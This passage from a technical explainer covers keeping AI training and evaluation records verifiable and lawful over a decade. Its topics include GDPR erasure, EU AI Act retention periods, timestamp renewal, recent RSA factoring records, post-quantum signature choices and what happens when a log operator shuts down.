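where m is the record written as a number, r is a random secret, and g and h are fixed elements of a group. For every possible m there is an r that gives the same c. After the firm deletes m and r, even unlimited computing power cannot reveal which record the commitment contained. The drawback is that somebody with a large quantum computer could work out an r for a false record and pass it off as the original. A salted hash should withstand that attack, but its secrecy depends on the hash function.

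The firm can encrypt the whole letter before putting it in the log, then destroy the key when the mother asks, so it needs no separate store for the letter. But every mirror and witness that copied the log may still have the encrypted text, and a backup may still have the key. The EDPB warns that even perfect encryption "will be overtaken by time" if the ledger lasts indefinitely. This makes encryption the weakest of the three remedies for a medical letter, which can embarrass someone fifty years later.

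The guidelines are not entirely consistent about hashes. One passage accepts a keyed hash as proof that a record existed, while another advises against putting hashed personal data on a blockchain at all. It is safest to ask first whether the entry has to concern a person. For example, the tester could have described the error without quoting the letter.

Erasure also makes a model harder to audit. Once the vendor has deleted the letter, nobody can repeat the training of version 1.0 on exactly the same data. Deleting the letter from the dataset doesn't remove anything the model learned from it.

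### Names and secrets in the metadata

The e-mail addresses in Sigstore's public log are personal data too. The EDPB says retention limits apply to such identifiers as well as to a record's contents, and can extend to public keys and the transactions people signed with them. If the firm's engineer resigns and asks for the address to be removed, the log's operator could stop serving the entry and keep only its leaf hash. All other proofs would still work, but a monitor could no longer read that entry, and mirrors might still have it.

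The firm can avoid most of the problem by having its automated build sign releases, or by signing with an address for a role, such as "releases". Hashing the engineer's address would hide very little, since anyone who knows the address can compute the hash.

Permanent records may also reveal a company's trade secrets. Even if a firm registers only the hash of a statement, the issuer and subject remain readable in the envelope, and a subject such as "referral-triage-children" would disclose a product before its launch. A neutral identifier prevents this. To hide how often it retrains, the firm can put each day's records into its own Merkle tree and register only the root, so that outsiders see one entry a day however many models it trained. The drawback is that the firm can rewrite a record unnoticed until it registers the root that evening.

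### How long the law requires records

The EU's AI Act sets different retention periods for the technical documentation and logs of high-risk AI systems. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years after it puts the system on the market or into service. Providers and the organisations that use the system must keep its automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws, especially data protection law, require otherwise.

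The original Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to systems in listed areas, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Providers should check the current text of the Act for the date that applies to them. The date has little effect on the choice of storage, because the documentation has to last ten years in any case.

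Financial rules set similar terms. The EDPB notes that EU anti-money-laundering law requires firms to keep identification and transaction data for at least five years after a business relationship ends. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep many records for three or six years. Since 2023, brokers have been able to use either write-once storage or a system that logs every change and can restore the original.

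These laws set minimum periods, but the GDPR requires a company to delete personal data it no longer needs. The hospital should therefore store automatic logs that contain patients' text separately from the technical documentation. It can delete the logs after six months, or longer if it can justify that, and keep the documentation for ten years. It could start a new log every quarter and delete each whole log when its term ends, keeping only the final root. It should not put patients' text under a ten-year lock in compliance mode, because nobody could then shorten the lock after a valid erasure request.

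### Keys that expire or leak

Ten years is longer than most certificates last, so a reader will often need a trusted timestamp to confirm that the firm signed in time. It works as follows:

1. The firm's software hashes the record together with its signature and sends the hash to a time-stamping authority.
2. The authority adds the current time and signs both. It never sees the record.
3. A reader checks the authority's signature and compares the time with the dates in the firm's certificate.

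Timestamps are even more useful if a signing key is stolen. Suppose somebody copies the firm's private key on 1 May 2029. Records with an earlier timestamp are still good evidence, because the thief could not have made them. If the firm never used timestamps or a log, the thief can write any date on a forgery, and all the firm's signatures become doubtful. The firm could also exploit this doubt by claiming that its key leaked just before it signed an embarrassing evaluation result. If that result had been in a public log for years, the firm would have to explain why it never challenged it.

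A log's own key can be stolen too. Birkholz and colleagues allow the operator to roll the log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts with a new key. Honest issuers then have to re-register any entries they made after that point. A witness will not countersign a log that has become shorter, so the operator has to announce the rollback and agree with the witnesses on a new starting point.

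### RSA-896 and old 1024-bit signatures

An attacker can also calculate a private key instead of stealing it. In RSA, a widely used signature method, the public key contains a large number N, the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key and sign in the owner's name.

On 19 September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored a 270-digit challenge number into two 135-digit primes with help from the AI model Claude. The number is 896 bits long, and he published it with its factors in *RSA-896* (2026). Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that the work ran on idle GPUs. The previous record, RSA-260, has 862 bits. *New RSA number factored* rates a key of that size at 74 bits of security, far below the 128 bits that SHA-256 offers against collisions.

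For the best known method on ordinary computers, the work grows roughly as

exp(1.923 · (ln N)<sup>1/3</sup> · (ln ln N)<sup>2/3</sup>)

By this formula, a 1024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as RSA-896. An organisation with enough GPUs could manage that. A 2048-bit key takes about 35 billion times as much, which agrees with the estimate in *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks such records.

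Other attacks on 1024-bit keys also take less computing than they used to. *Entries Tagged "RSA"* (Schneier, 2026) describes researchers who forged 1024-bit signatures without factoring the key. This took 1,380 core-years, about half of what the record 829-bit factorization took in 2020. The attack works only on signatures without padding, the extra formatting that nearly all real systems add. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents working with cryptographers have since reduced the computing needed for such forgeries and found a way to factor the keys with less computing.

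Suppose the data vendor signed the manifest of an older medical dataset in 2010 with a 1024-bit key. In 2027 an attacker copies the public key from the vendor's certificate, factors it to work out the private key, and signs a different manifest, also dated 2010. Both signatures are valid, so a court cannot tell from them which manifest is the original. If the vendor put the manifest's hash in a log in 2010 and somebody kept the log's root hash, the court can check both versions against it, and only the original will match.

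### Renewing a timestamp before it fails

The time-stamping authority also signs with a key that will become breakable one day. The firm therefore needs a new timestamp over the old one while the old one is still sound:

```
2026   T1  =  timestamp over (record, signature)        RSA-2048
2027   T2  =  timestamp over (record, signature, T1)    post-quantum
```

A reader in 2038 checks T2 first. If it is valid, T1 already existed in 2027. If nobody could forge RSA-2048 signatures then, T1 is genuine, and the record existed in 2026. If the firm had waited to add T2 until after RSA-2048 failed, T2 would prove only that T1 existed by then, and somebody could have forged T1 after the failure.

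Renewal takes little work because one timestamp on the root of a Merkle tree can cover every record in the tree. The example developer, with 10,000 records a day, would have 36.5 million after ten years. It would need one new timestamp for all of them, plus a proof of 26 hashes for each record it wanted to show.

*Is RSA broken?* reports that NIST plans to advise against RSA in 2030 and disallow it in 2035. If the firm puts a high-risk system on the market in 2028, it must keep the documentation until 2038, so at least one renewal falls within the legal term.

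Those dates may be too late. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but have not published their methods. Both now aim to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers, by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to move faster (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies joined the call (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

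Renewal works only if it happens before the cryptography is broken, and the firm may not hear of the break in time. The firm therefore has good reason to add a post-quantum timestamp now to records that must last ten years.

### Which post-quantum signature?

ML-DSA, which log developers have begun to adopt, relies on problems about module lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). In November 2026, Anthropic shared a new quantum algorithm for some of these problems. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026), by a group of cryptographers who review such discoveries, concludes that attacking ML-DSA with this algorithm would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. But the assessment also shows that larger versions of ML-DSA would gain much less security against quantum computers than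 experts had believed, and CIRG expects the attack to improve soon. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) likewise finds that the algorithm does not break lattice-based cryptography. NIST (2026) has assessed the results and remains confident in its standards.

CIRG advises people to continue the move, choose the highest security level that each application can support and make it easy to replace a method. The specification for log checkpoints recommends ML-DSA-44, the lowest of the three levels. The table shows what a higher level would cost for a checkpoint with signatures from the operator and three witnesses:

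| Method | Underlying problem | One signature | Four signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519, a common method today | Elliptic curves | 64 bytes | 256 bytes |
| ML-DSA-44 | Module lattices | 2,420 bytes | 9,680 bytes |
| ML-DSA-87 | Module lattices | 4,627 bytes | 18,508 bytes |
| SLH-DSA, smallest version | Hash functions | 7,856 bytes | 31,424 bytes |

Even 31 KB is a small amount of data for a hospital that installs a few models a year, but the size matters more for a busy log whose users download a checkpoint every time they run a check.

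CIRG also encourages hybrids, which combine methods with different mathematical foundations. A log could sign each checkpoint with both ML-DSA-87 and SLH-DSA. Readers would then need to require both signatures, because a reader who accepts either one alone is only as safe as the weaker method.

### Why the tree outlasts its signatures

Quantum computers threaten RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography because both have a regular mathematical structure that Shor's algorithm exploits. Schneier explains that the number of steps in the quantum part grows only with the square of the key's length, so doubling the length makes the attack about four times as long. Nobody has yet run the attack at a useful scale. *Is RSA broken?* lists 21 as the largest number factored this way, but it also cites a 2025 estimate that fewer than a million imperfect quantum bits would be enough for a real attack.

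SHA-256 has no known structure of this kind. The best general quantum attack, Grover's algorithm, reduces a search through 2<sup>256</sup> possibilities to about 2<sup>128</sup> steps, which is still out of reach. Quantum methods for finding collisions need only about 2<sup>85</sup> steps in theory, but they also need an enormous quantum memory.

Inclusion and consistency proofs consist only of hashes, so a hospital that saved a log's root in 2026 can still check proofs against it after the operator's signature method has failed. The signature only shows that the root came from the log, and the hospital checked that when it saved the root.

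If SHA-256 weakens, the first successful attacks will probably be collisions, in which someone creates two records with the same hash. A dishonest firm could then prepare such a pair and later swap one for the other, but it could not yet replace an honest record from years earlier. Operators would need to move to a new hash function before that kind of replacement became possible. They would have to hash the records themselves again, because a new hash of the old hash would match a forged record as well as the original. The firm therefore has to keep the files as well as their hashes. A record it has erased, such as the one it erased for the child's mother, can no longer get a new hash.

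### When the operator closes

A log's operator may go out of business or close the service, as Amazon did with QLDB, long before the log's cryptography fails. Readers can still verify existing receipts if they have kept the log's public key. But nobody can obtain new receipts or consistency proofs unless someone else has a full copy of the log.

An operator that closes in an orderly way can publish a last checkpoint, have the witnesses countersign it, hand the files to at least two other organisations and destroy its private key. A successor can record the old log's final root as the first entry in its own log. If the operator disappears, whoever buys its computers may find the key and sign new checkpoints. Readers should then reject any checkpoint that covers more entries than the last one the witnesses signed.
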